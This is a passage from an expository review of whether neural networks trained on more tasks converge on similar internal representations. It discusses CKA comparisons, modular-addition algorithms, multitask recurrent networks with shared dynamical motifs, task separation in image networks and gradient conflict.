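Yang and Park describe the networks' maps as "markedly different", which qualifies but doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that more tasks reduce variation across seeds. They based this description on plots rather than CKA, and half of their training examples introduced temporary cities with explicit coordinates, while Park's data had no such examples. CKA can also be high even when networks differ in weaker directions of activity. If those differences determine what a network can learn next, two networks with a CKA of 0.89 aren't necessarily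 interchangeable.

Two interventions suggest that differences in representation cause the differences in accuracy. In a separate version of the setup, supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. Yang and Park also trained two poor networks to reproduce the layer-5 activity of a good one, and continued this training during fine-tuning. This raised the networks' accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to reproduce the good network's outputs instead left both at 0.07.

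Copying activity between networks also helped Pythia, a family of small language models, answer questions that required combining two facts. In the version with 160 million weights, copying from a deep layer of a better network raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept the network close to its own earlier activity reached 0.26.

Yang and Park also found a case where the difficulty of updating a map was not limited to distance. They trained networks on data in which no question connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. These networks formed two separate maps, and none of the 30 fine-tuning runs passed the study's threshold of 0.205 on mixed questions. Further training on all seven tasks, now with questions that connected the two groups, blurred the maps together without properly joining them, and none of 25 runs passed. Copying the activity of a network that had learned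 both groups at once raised accuracy to 0.32.

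## Experiments: networks that behave alike but differ inside

The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis relies on the assumption that networks that solve the same tasks also represent them alike. In theory this assumption can be false, and several experiments test it by comparing the internal representations of networks that behave almost identically. Most of these experiments involve only one task, so they show how much representations can differ when networks learn a single task, not whether training on more tasks would remove those differences.

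### Different histories, same final task

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether early training has a lasting effect on a network. Mutlu trained pairs of small image networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

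Mutlu measured the difference in representation as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means perfect similarity. A pair counted as matched in behaviour once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates of shared training, and their average difference in representation at that point was 0.139. Five pairs trained for longer.

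| Shared updates | Average difference, five pairs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.153 |
| 25,000 | 0.163 |
| 50,000 | 0.190 |

The rise could be chance, but the difference showed no sign of disappearing, even after 50,000 updates (128 passes through the shared data).

Three controls help to interpret this result:

- **Same labels throughout.** In five pairs, Mutlu replaced the two halves of the digits with upright and rotated images of all ten. The difference was still 0.162, so it doesn't depend on learning the digits in separate groups.
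- **Linear probes.** Mutlu trained new classifiers on each network's last hidden layer. With 500 examples per digit, their accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. The two networks therefore held nearly the same information about the digits, but arranged it differently.
- **A different unit.** A ReLU unit passes back no training signal when its input is negative, which might preserve traces of earlier training. Replacing ReLU with a version that always passes some signal reduced the difference after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but five is too few to be confident about the cause.

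The study has no baseline for networks that differ only in random seed, so it's hard to say whether 0.19 is large. A difference of 0.139 corresponds to a CKA of 0.86, about the same as Park found between networks trained on different pairs of tasks, where it counted as evidence for convergence. The behavioural match is also loose. After 10,000 updates, paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of images, although each misclassified only about 1.5%, which suggests they mostly made different mistakes. Mutlu also used no weight decay, the penalty that fixes the kernel in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. The experiment shows that history can matter when there is one final task, but it doesn't test whether a longer list of final tasks would erase that effect.

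### Networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match for every input. Each network draws a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel also gives an image, which shows how the unit responds to every input.

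Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones by altering and recombining the networks that generated them. The algorithm had no target image. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. For each image, they then used gradient descent to train a network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce it. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals.

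The two networks' hidden units differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull wink or widen its mouth, but in the trained network such changes produced meaningless distortions.

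Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information that belongs together, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, is split into separate pieces. It is entangled because features that should vary independently change together. For example, changing the size of the trained apple also alters its stem. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too.

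One objection is that the trained network might contain orderly features spread across many units. Kumar and colleagues looked for them with principal component analysis, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, which still distorted the trained network's skull image but changed the evolved network's in meaningful ways. Networks made only of ReLU units were fractured as well. However, the comparison relies heavily on visual judgement and covers just three images.

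Later work shows that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions to the same task. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer symmetry. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to judge whether the image was still recognisable. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 on every image, while those pruned by the new method scored at least 0.05. The best number of layers depended on the image.

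Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the architecture and changed the training objective. In one version, a second network compressed each hidden unit's picture into two numbers and reconstructed the picture from them. The reconstruction error served as a penalty on the drawing network, which encouraged simple, regular patterns. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly, but its hidden units' pictures were visibly more regular. So networks with fractured or orderly representations can draw nearly the same image, and wiring, depth and extra penalties influence which kind training produces.

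### From one image to many tasks

Kumar and colleagues treat each picture as a small version of everything a language model knows, with each pixel as a separate question. But the pixels are inputs to one task, and drawing one skull creates little pressure to reuse anything. A network can store the skull's two halves separately and still draw it perfectly. If it had to draw thousands of skulls this way, it would need to learn each new feature twice, so a shared description of both halves would be more useful.

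Kumar and colleagues propose this experiment, with two, four, eight or even trillions of skulls, but leave it for future work. They think more examples might cause a network to unify its representation, or might only produce more fracture with a lower error. Unification would directly show more sharing within a network, but to test convergence, researchers would also need to train several networks on each number of skulls and compare them.

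Evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a model could give better answers either because it has one method of addition or because it has many that happen to cover more cases.

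*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which Feucht and colleagues looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The model used the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is evidence that a broadly trained network can share a mechanism across tasks, and it counts against fracture for at least this skill. It doesn't show that other language models use the same mechanism.

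### One algorithm or two?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. It is a useful test because researchers can work out in detail how a small network performs it. Earlier work had found that a network can do this with an algorithm now known as the *clock*, in which it places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

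*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks use a different method, the *pizza*. These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Which algorithm appeared depended on the network's width and the strength of its attention, and the switch from one to the other was sharp.

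The two methods also give different scores to the possible answers. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the score for answer c to the sum a + b is proportional to

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k = 2πf/n, n is the modulus (12 on a clock), and f is a whole number called the frequency. Raising f spreads the numbers around the circle in larger steps. The extra factor in the pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other when f = 1, this distance is zero and the network gets no information about the answer. It therefore needs other frequencies as well.

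McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods implement the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each unit in the networks responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and this group acts as an approximate remainder. The networks identify the answer by combining several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of n.

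They tested this in networks with one to four layers by replacing the units' activity with fitted sine waves. In many of these tests accuracy didn't fall, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then grouped units by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. Across hundreds of groups, they found that the architectures associated with the clock and the pizza form geometrically equivalent representations.

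However, networks can share an abstract algorithm and still have a low CKA. Suppose each of two networks represents numbers on m circles of equal size, one per frequency. Each kernel is then a sum of cosines,

K(i, j) = Σ cos(2πf(i − j)/n),

with one term for each of the network's frequencies. For odd n, cosines with different frequencies cancel when multiplied and summed over all pairs of numbers, which leaves

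CKA = s/m,

where s is the number of frequencies that the networks share. For n = 59, there are 29 possible frequencies. If each network picks five at random, they share 0.86 on average, so the average CKA is about 0.17. Networks with no frequency in common have a CKA of 0, even if they always give the same answers.

Modular addition is therefore a counterexample to convergence if networks must use the same frequencies, but not if they only need to share a strategy. This one task leaves the choice of frequencies open, and a second task might narrow it. For n = 66, also having to report the sum's remainder when divided by 6 could favour f = 11, which repeats every six numbers, but neither study tests this.

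### Different cues behind the same answers

Networks can also give the right answers by relying on different parts of the input. In the stitching tests described earlier, Smith and colleagues joined a network that relied on colour to one that relied on shape. Both networks were over 98% accurate on digits whose background colour matched the label.

They also cut a digit network in two and rejoined it with a layer trained to shift every label by one, so that it classified a 7 as an 8, for example. This worked too, especially in later layers. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that both halves treat an image as the same thing. They also joined the lower half of a network trained to reproduce pictures of clothing to the upper half of one trained to reproduce digits. With a suitable joining layer, the hybrid turned clothes into digit-like images.

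Smith and colleagues found that stitching two networks together worked in only one direction. They used one network trained on ordinary photos and another trained on a version of the ImageNet photo collection in which texture no longer helps to identify objects. When they fed the second network's activity into the ordinary one, the correct label was among the top five guesses 72% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary network on its own task. The reverse stitch succeeded, with 92% against a baseline of 83%. They suggest that the first stitch failed because the sending network had learned its own task less well and separated the classes less clearly.

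*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* finds similar false matches with other ways of training the joining layer and proposes testing compatibility in both directions.

Each network in the colour-and-digit test had only one task. Adding a second task, naming digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, would rule out any network that had discarded shape, but the remaining networks could still represent colour and shape differently from one another.

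### What would count as a multitask counterexample

Koepke and colleagues cite Smith and Kumar's studies as evidence that networks can behave alike without sharing internal structure. That is a fair reading, but neither study varied the number of tasks. The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis predicts that networks' representations become more alike as the networks train on more tasks, so even two very different networks trained on fifty tasks wouldn't refute it if networks trained on five differed more.

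A counterexample would be a series of experiments in which separately trained networks don't become more alike as the number of training tasks grows. Each new task would have to rule out some representations, and the rest of the training would have to stay the same. The similarity scores would need a shuffled baseline, and any remaining difference between the networks would have to be more than a stretching of the same features.

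All the networks would need to perform well on every task. Gutheil and colleagues, for example, counted only networks that solved all their tasks perfectly. The networks would also need to perform well on new inputs, because two networks with perfect training scores could be at very different stages of learning. One of Sheppard and colleagues' transformers learned its training examples of modular division in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones, and regular patterns formed gradually in between.

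Park's experiment with cities meets many of these conditions, and similarity rose. The closest thing to a counterexample is Yang and Park's set of networks with visibly different maps, but all of those networks were trained on the same seven tasks. Mutlu's procedure could provide a stronger test if the shared final training covered one, two, four or eight tasks, and if it included extra pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed.

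## Experiments: recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Most of the experiments so far compared separate networks. Others test whether one network uses the same parts for several tasks, and some of the most detailed results come from small recurrent networks trained on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. These networks develop parts that perform particular steps, such as remembering a direction, and combine them in different ways for different tasks. They therefore form neither a single representation for all tasks nor a separate one for each.

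### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University and Stanford trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks. In each task, the network receives one or two stimuli. Each stimulus has a direction and a strength, and can arrive through either of two input channels. The network must indicate a direction or, in some tasks, hold still. A separate input specifies the task.

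In the *Anti* task, one stimulus appears and the network must indicate the opposite direction, so the correct answer for a stimulus at 90° is 270°. In the *comparison* task, two stimuli of different strength appear together in channel 1, and the network must indicate the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add steps to these. In *delayed comparison*, for example, the stimuli appear one after the other, so the network must also remember the first.

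Because its input always identifies the current task, the network could in principle keep 20 separate circuits. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a task cue, and it developed separate solutions for its two tasks.

The team measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli within each task. This *task variance* is high if the unit carries information about the stimulus in that task. Each unit has a profile of 20 numbers, one per task. The team grouped units with similar profiles and found about 15 clusters in an example network.

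Silencing a cluster affected performance on some tasks but not others. One cluster mattered mainly for Anti and its variants, and two others for comparisons in channel 1 and channel 2. The clusters therefore corresponded to steps shared by several tasks rather than to individual tasks.

The clearest case involved two tasks in which both channels carry stimuli, but the network must compare those in one channel and ignore the other. Most units belonged to a channel-1 group, a channel-2 group or a shared group. Without the channel-1 group, the network could no longer perform the task that depends on channel 1, but it could still perform the other comparison tasks. Removing the shared group impaired every comparison task. The connections explain this pattern, because the two channel groups suppress each other and both send their activity to the shared group, which is critical for the decision.

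Not every network formed clusters. The team trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, mattered most. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus units had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh units (activity between −1 and 1) or rectified tanh units (activity between 0 and 1) had only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed.

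### Dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why silencing a cluster has such selective effects. They simplified the inputs, which left 15 of the tasks, and analysed how activity moves over time. At each step, a network's activity h changes to

h_next = (1 − γ)h + γσ(Wh + Vu + b),

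where u is the input, W and V are tables of weights, b is a constant for each unit, σ is the activation function and γ is 0.2. A *fixed point* is a pattern of activity that this step leaves unchanged. A change in the input, such as the end of a stimulus, can move the fixed points or create new ones.

A *dynamical motif* is a recurring pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that performs a particular computation. Driscoll and colleagues describe several kinds, including these:

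- An attractor can store information. In tasks that require remembering a direction, the fixed points form a ring. Activity near the ring moves onto it but doesn't drift along it, so the network can remember 90° by settling at the matching point.
- A decision boundary separates two answers. Activity slightly to one side of an unstable fixed point moves towards one answer, and activity slightly to the other side moves towards the other.
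- A rotation turns a memory into a response. During the delay, the ring lies in directions that the output weights ignore. At the signal to respond, it rotates into directions that they read.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for shared motifs by dividing each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and computing every unit's variance in each period. Each network tended to use the same units in periods that required similar computations, even when those periods belonged to different tasks.

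They then checked whether two tasks use the same fixed points. They gave the network a blend of the two tasks' inputs, (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other without changing stability.

By this test, a task that requires indicating a remembered direction uses the same ring as a task that requires indicating the opposite direction. The tasks differ earlier, while the stimulus is present, when activity moves towards a different fixed point in each. The ring then stores the response direction, so a stimulus at 90° is stored at 90° in one task and 270° in the other.

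Two category tasks shared a pair of point attractors that stored only which half of the circle a stimulus came from. Sharing this memory meant that the latent variable could not be recovered, because the memory no longer contained the exact direction.

Some tasks used their own motifs, including an Anti task without a delay and two tasks about matching stimuli. However, the test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at ruling it out because, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed point that jumps along one path between two inputs might move smoothly along another.

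*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* found a similar mixture in 20 networks that each learned five simulated economic choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a subspace nearly at right angles to these for the fifth, which required memory because it presented its options in sequence.

### Why networks share parts

To test whether networks share motifs only because they have too few units to do otherwise, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise. These networks still shared motifs. Under the intersection argument, a wide layer could hold a separate solution for each task, but training didn't produce that result even in these larger networks.

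Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks reuse parts across tasks because the tasks have steps in common. All 15 tasks are built from a short list of steps, so a network that learns to remember a direction can use that ability in several of them. This makes the sharing less surprising, and it may not occur with tasks that have little in common. They also didn't measure how sharing changes as the number of tasks grows, so the study doesn't show that more tasks cause more sharing.

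The task periods that used similar activity were more consistent across trained networks with different architectures and activation functions than across untrained ones. This is some evidence of convergence, but two networks can each reuse parts across the same tasks and still represent the stimuli differently.

### Silencing and reusing a motif

The motifs explain the selective damage. Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster that was active when the network responded after a delay. In two memory tasks, the fixed points hardly moved while the stimulus was present, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the output directions, so the network couldn't respond correctly. Tasks without a delayed response were unaffected. But the match between clusters and motifs is only approximate. The cut-off between clusters is arbitrary, and Driscoll and colleagues sometimes had to silence two neighbouring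 clusters together.

They also tested whether a network could reuse its motifs for a new task. They trained networks on every task except one, in which the network must remember a stimulus and then indicate the opposite direction. They then froze those weights and trained only the input for the new task. In a network of 256 units, this input has 256 weights, compared with 65,536 between the units. The networks learned the new task quickly.

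Pretraining on just two tasks worked about as well, provided that one required a response in the opposite direction and the other required memory. If neither task required an opposite response, learning was slow and variable. These networks had to develop a new motif for the stimulus period, but they still reused the old one for memory. The matching tasks, which had their own motifs, were harder to learn this way than by training all the weights.

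Park's distance training, by contrast, often failed to place invented cities on the network's shared map. That training could change every weight, whereas training only one input leaves the network far fewer alternatives to reusing its existing parts.

The 2019 team had also found that networks could perform some of their tasks when a combination of other tasks' inputs replaced the usual task input. For example, networks trained on a delayed Anti task could still perform it when the team replaced its input with the input for Anti plus the input for a delayed response minus the input for an immediate response. This combination never occurred in training. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so the networks had learned only some of the relations between tasks.

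### Specialised units or specialised subspaces

Whether tasks share parts of a network also depends on whether a part means a single unit or a direction in activity space. Suppose a network has two units with activity a + b and a − b, where one task needs only a and the other needs only b. Silencing either unit damages both tasks, so the tasks appear to share everything. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one direction for a and another for b, and silencing either direction damages only one task.

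Driscoll and colleagues suggest that training places motifs that might interfere with each other at right angles. If activity can't be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when no unit is active in both, so these motifs need separate units. Tanh units can have negative activity, so two motifs can share units and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. This may explain why tanh networks appeared to have so few clusters. Rectified tanh networks complicate this explanation, because their activity is never negative, yet most of them had few clusters in the 2019 study. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, which had different training penalties, rectified tanh units did specialise.

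Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested the idea by silencing subspaces as well as units. They trained networks on 11 of the original tasks and compared Anti with comparison, which have no computational steps in common. For each unit they calculated

(V_A − V_C) / (V_A + V_C),

where V_A is its variance in Anti and V_C its variance in comparison. They called a unit specialised if this number was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that one variance was more than three times the other. By this standard, 74% of units specialised in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks.

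They then fitted a linear map Q to transform the activity h, and divided Qh into one part for each task and a remainder. They trained Q so that each task's part contained enough information to produce that task's answers. To silence a part, at every time step they applied Q, set the part to zero and transformed the activity back. Q could be one of three kinds of map: a reordering of the units, which tests for specialised units; a rotation, which tests for subspaces at right angles; or an invertible map with a limit on how unevenly it can stretch the space, which tests for subspaces at other angles.

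Neuroscientists speak of a double dissociation when damage to one part impairs only task 1 and damage to another impairs only task 2. Saha and colleagues measure it with the score

max(0, min(D₁, D₂) − max(C₁, C₂)),

where D₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 when they silence its own part, and C₁ is the drop on task 1 when they silence the other task's part. D₂ and C₂ are the same for task 2. The score is therefore the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects.

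For example, they trained other networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The table gives the average accuracy of ten networks after silencing each part found by a general linear map.

| Silenced part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. In the last row, silencing the remainder harmed both tasks about equally, which shows that separate parts can coexist with a shared one.

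The scores for Anti and comparison depended heavily on the kind of part.

| What they silenced | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better choice of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So in tanh networks the tasks rely on partly separate activity, even though silencing units can't separate the tasks. The small decline from 0.73 to 0.70 in softplus networks must come from the fitting, since every rotation is also a general linear map. CKA can't distinguish specialised units from specialised subspaces, because rotations don't change its value.

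### Could the fitted map create the separation?

With 256 units and a flexible map, a method that looks for separate subspaces might find them for any pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues also kept the version of the map that gave the best separation during fitting, by an approximate measure. Testing on new trials shows whether the chosen map works, but not whether an equally flexible map would have worked on any other pair.

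Three controls address this concern. First, the method failed to separate related tasks. For the comparison task and its delayed version, the best score from any linear map tested was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Scores were equally low for the comparison task and a version that also requires ignoring one channel. Low scores are expected if related tasks share machinery, although a failed search doesn't prove that no separating subspaces exist.

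The other two controls used the ten motion-and-colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for maps fitted to the real answers. So flexibility alone doesn't produce the separation in these networks. The evidence is less complete for Anti and comparison, because Saha and colleagues don't report random maps or shuffled answers for that pair.

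In the same networks, the single direction that best predicted the motion signal explained 77% of its variance, but silencing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A linear probe can therefore find a direction that predicts a signal well but has little effect on performance. Separating the tasks required about 15 dimensions for each. Rotations and reorderings of the units scored close to zero, so anyone who tried only those would have concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

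### Reusable operations in animals

Comparisons with animals suggest that the order of training matters too. In the 2019 study, some networks learned the tasks one after another, with the weights that mattered for earlier tasks protected. In these networks, more units took part in both of the tasks that require ignoring a channel than in networks that learned all the tasks together. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks also resembled the sequentially trained networks more closely.

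In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) report evidence from mice for reuse of an operation. They trained mice to listen to two tones, one second apart, and after another second to lick a spout if the tones matched. The first tone alone doesn't predict the correct response, so a mouse has to remember the tone during the first delay and whether to lick during the second.

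The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. A linear classifier trained to distinguish high tones from low ones during the first delay also predicted better than chance whether the mouse would lick after the second delay. The same subspace therefore held two kinds of memory, much as Driscoll and colleagues' ring can hold a direction for several tasks. The more the two memories overlapped, the better the mice performed.

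The neurons also formed clusters, including a tone cluster that mainly distinguished tones while they played and a memory cluster that was most informative during the delays. Osako and colleagues silenced these clusters only in recurrent networks fitted to the recordings. Silencing the tone cluster impaired performance during the tones, and silencing the memory cluster impaired it during the delays. In the mice, they could only inhibit a whole brain region at a time, which lowered accuracy in nearly every period of the task. The reuse was mainly between two steps of a single task, so the experiment doesn't show that mice use the same memory subspace for different tasks.

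## Experiments: image and arithmetic networks in which tasks separate

Recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks reuse parts because the tasks have steps in common. Recognising a face and recognising a teapot overlap less obviously, and several studies have found that networks trained on such pairs do much of the processing for each task in separate parts. This is evidence against sharing within a network, at least for some tasks, but not against convergence between networks.

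### How many layers can two tasks share?

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, forced networks to share processing between two tasks to measure how much the tasks could share. Both tasks used two-second clips, with background noise to make them harder. One was to identify which of 587 words occurs in the middle of a speech clip, and the other was to assign a music clip to one of 41 genres. They tested nearly 200 candidate designs on each task separately, and the same 12-layer design performed best on both.

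Kell and colleagues then trained seven branched versions of this design on both tasks. In each version, the tasks share every layer up to a branch point and have separate copies of the remaining layers. The version that shares no layers did better than the version that shares everything up to the classification layers. But versions that share a few early layers did almost as well as the fully separate one. Among the versions with no significant loss in performance, the one with the most sharing had seven shared layers, followed by five separate layers for each task. Only three of the seven shared layers have trainable weights.

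Kell and colleagues note that the fully separate version has nearly twice as many weights as the fully shared one, so its advantage may come from size rather than separation. The method also shows only how much the tasks *can* share without performing worse. The design prevents sharing after the branch point, so the experiment can't show how much a network would share without an imposed split.

Dobs, Kell and colleagues applied the same method to images in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?* (2019). The tasks were to recognise 1,000 people from their faces and to name 600 categories of object. This time even the network that shared all its layers did nearly as well as two separate networks.

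| | Faces correct | Objects correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | 94.60% | 57.22% |
| One network, all layers shared | 93.99% | 55.37% |

This surprised Dobs and colleagues, because the two tasks seem to require different features. They had tested the separate networks on ten new people and ten new kinds of object, by training a classifier on the activity near the end of each network. The classifier identified 50% of the objects correctly from the face network's activity and 88% from the object network's. It identified 65% of the faces correctly from the object network's activity and 100% from the face network's. Guessing would give 10%.

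A common pool of features might serve both tasks well, or the shared layers might contain a hidden division that nobody had built in. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A division inside the shared layers

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks trained on both face and object recognition develop separate systems for the two, although nothing in their design requires it. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. A network can therefore have a fully shared architecture and lose almost no accuracy, yet share much less processing between tasks than that architecture allows.

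The two tasks use different images. A unit that detects eyes will be active for photographs of people and mostly inactive for photographs of furniture, whatever the network has to output. Some of the separation could therefore reflect the content of the images more than the tasks, and the same is true of speech and music.

The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* supports this reading. It describes a network that developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words through contrastive learning, without a separate task for each category. Silencing the face-selective units made the network worse at recognising dog breeds and other categories that depend on facial features, so units that look specialised for faces can also help identify animals.

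### Related and unrelated tasks on the same images

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, avoided the problem by using the same images for every task. They took about half a million photographs from ImageNet and printed one of 15 three-letter labels on each, at a random size, colour and position. Each photograph also belonged to one of 15 broad categories and one of 234 narrow ones.

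Scholte and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Both learned the narrow categories. One copy also learned the broad categories, which are closely related, and the other learned to read the printed labels, which are unrelated to the object. To see which task a unit served, they removed the information it carried and recorded how much the network's answers to each task changed.

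In the network with related tasks, most units in the second to fifth layers contributed to both tasks. In the network with unrelated tasks, units in these layers divided more clearly between the tasks, and sharing decreased towards the higher layers. The first layer was an exception. The unrelated tasks shared less of it than Scholte and colleagues had predicted, perhaps because reading needs little more than horizontal and vertical lines.

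The evidence that depth affects sharing is weaker than the evidence that relatedness does. Scholte and colleagues show sharing as a map of coloured cells, without a score, and they compare only one network of each kind. In the fully connected layers, removing any single unit changed little in either network, so we can learn little about sharing from those layers.

Their related tasks are also an extreme case. A photograph's narrow category determines its broad one, so the extra task rules out almost no representations, while reading the label does rule some out. This complicates the expectation that more tasks will produce one shared representation, because the tasks that add the most constraints are those that require something new, and in this experiment that was the task that separated.

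### Negative transfer and gradient conflict

Separation may be useful because tasks can interfere. In negative transfer, a network does worse on a task when it also learns another one. In Caruana's road network, by contrast, the side tasks improved steering. The usual explanation for negative transfer is gradient conflict. The gradient of a task's loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If two tasks have gradients that point in opposing directions, a change that helps one will, taken alone, hurt the other.

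Suppose a road's centre c and width w are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A network has a single hidden unit, h = ac + bw, and simply copies h to both outputs. One task is to report the centre and the other is to report the width. The average squared errors are

L_centre = (a − 1)² + b²

L_width = a² + (b − 1)².

Training starts from a = b = 0 and follows the sum of the two gradients with a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

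| Updates | a and b | Error on each task | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.77 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |

Training on the centre alone would bring that task's error to 0, so learning the width as well leaves its error 0.5 higher, which is negative transfer. However, the second update lowered both errors even though the gradients already conflicted, so a negative cosine between gradients does not prove harm. It is even weaker evidence at the end of training, because the two gradients must sum to zero at any minimum of the summed loss and therefore point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

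The errors depend on how related the two tasks are. Each error is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two answers. If the second task is to report 0.8c + 0.6w, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the centre, both errors fall to 0.1. With a second hidden unit and trainable output weights, both errors can reach 0 even if the tasks are unrelated.

Some training methods remove the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other task. After the first update in the example, this would make the next step about 1.5 times as long but leave its direction unchanged, and training would still end at a = b = 0.5. Such methods may help training find a good solution, but they can't create one if the network lacks the capacity for it. Another approach is to group tasks that help each other and train a separate network for each group, so that nothing is shared between groups.

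### Five arithmetic rules and a penalty on connections

A second hidden unit removes the conflict but doesn't determine whether the tasks separate. One unit could hold the centre and the other the width, or both could hold mixtures. The form of the penalty on large weights can decide between these. Compare two linear networks that solve both tasks perfectly:

- The *separate* network has hidden units c and w. It needs two weights of 1 in each layer.
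- The *mixed* network has hidden units (c + w)/√2 and (c − w)/√2. It needs four weights of about 0.71 (ignoring sign) in each layer.

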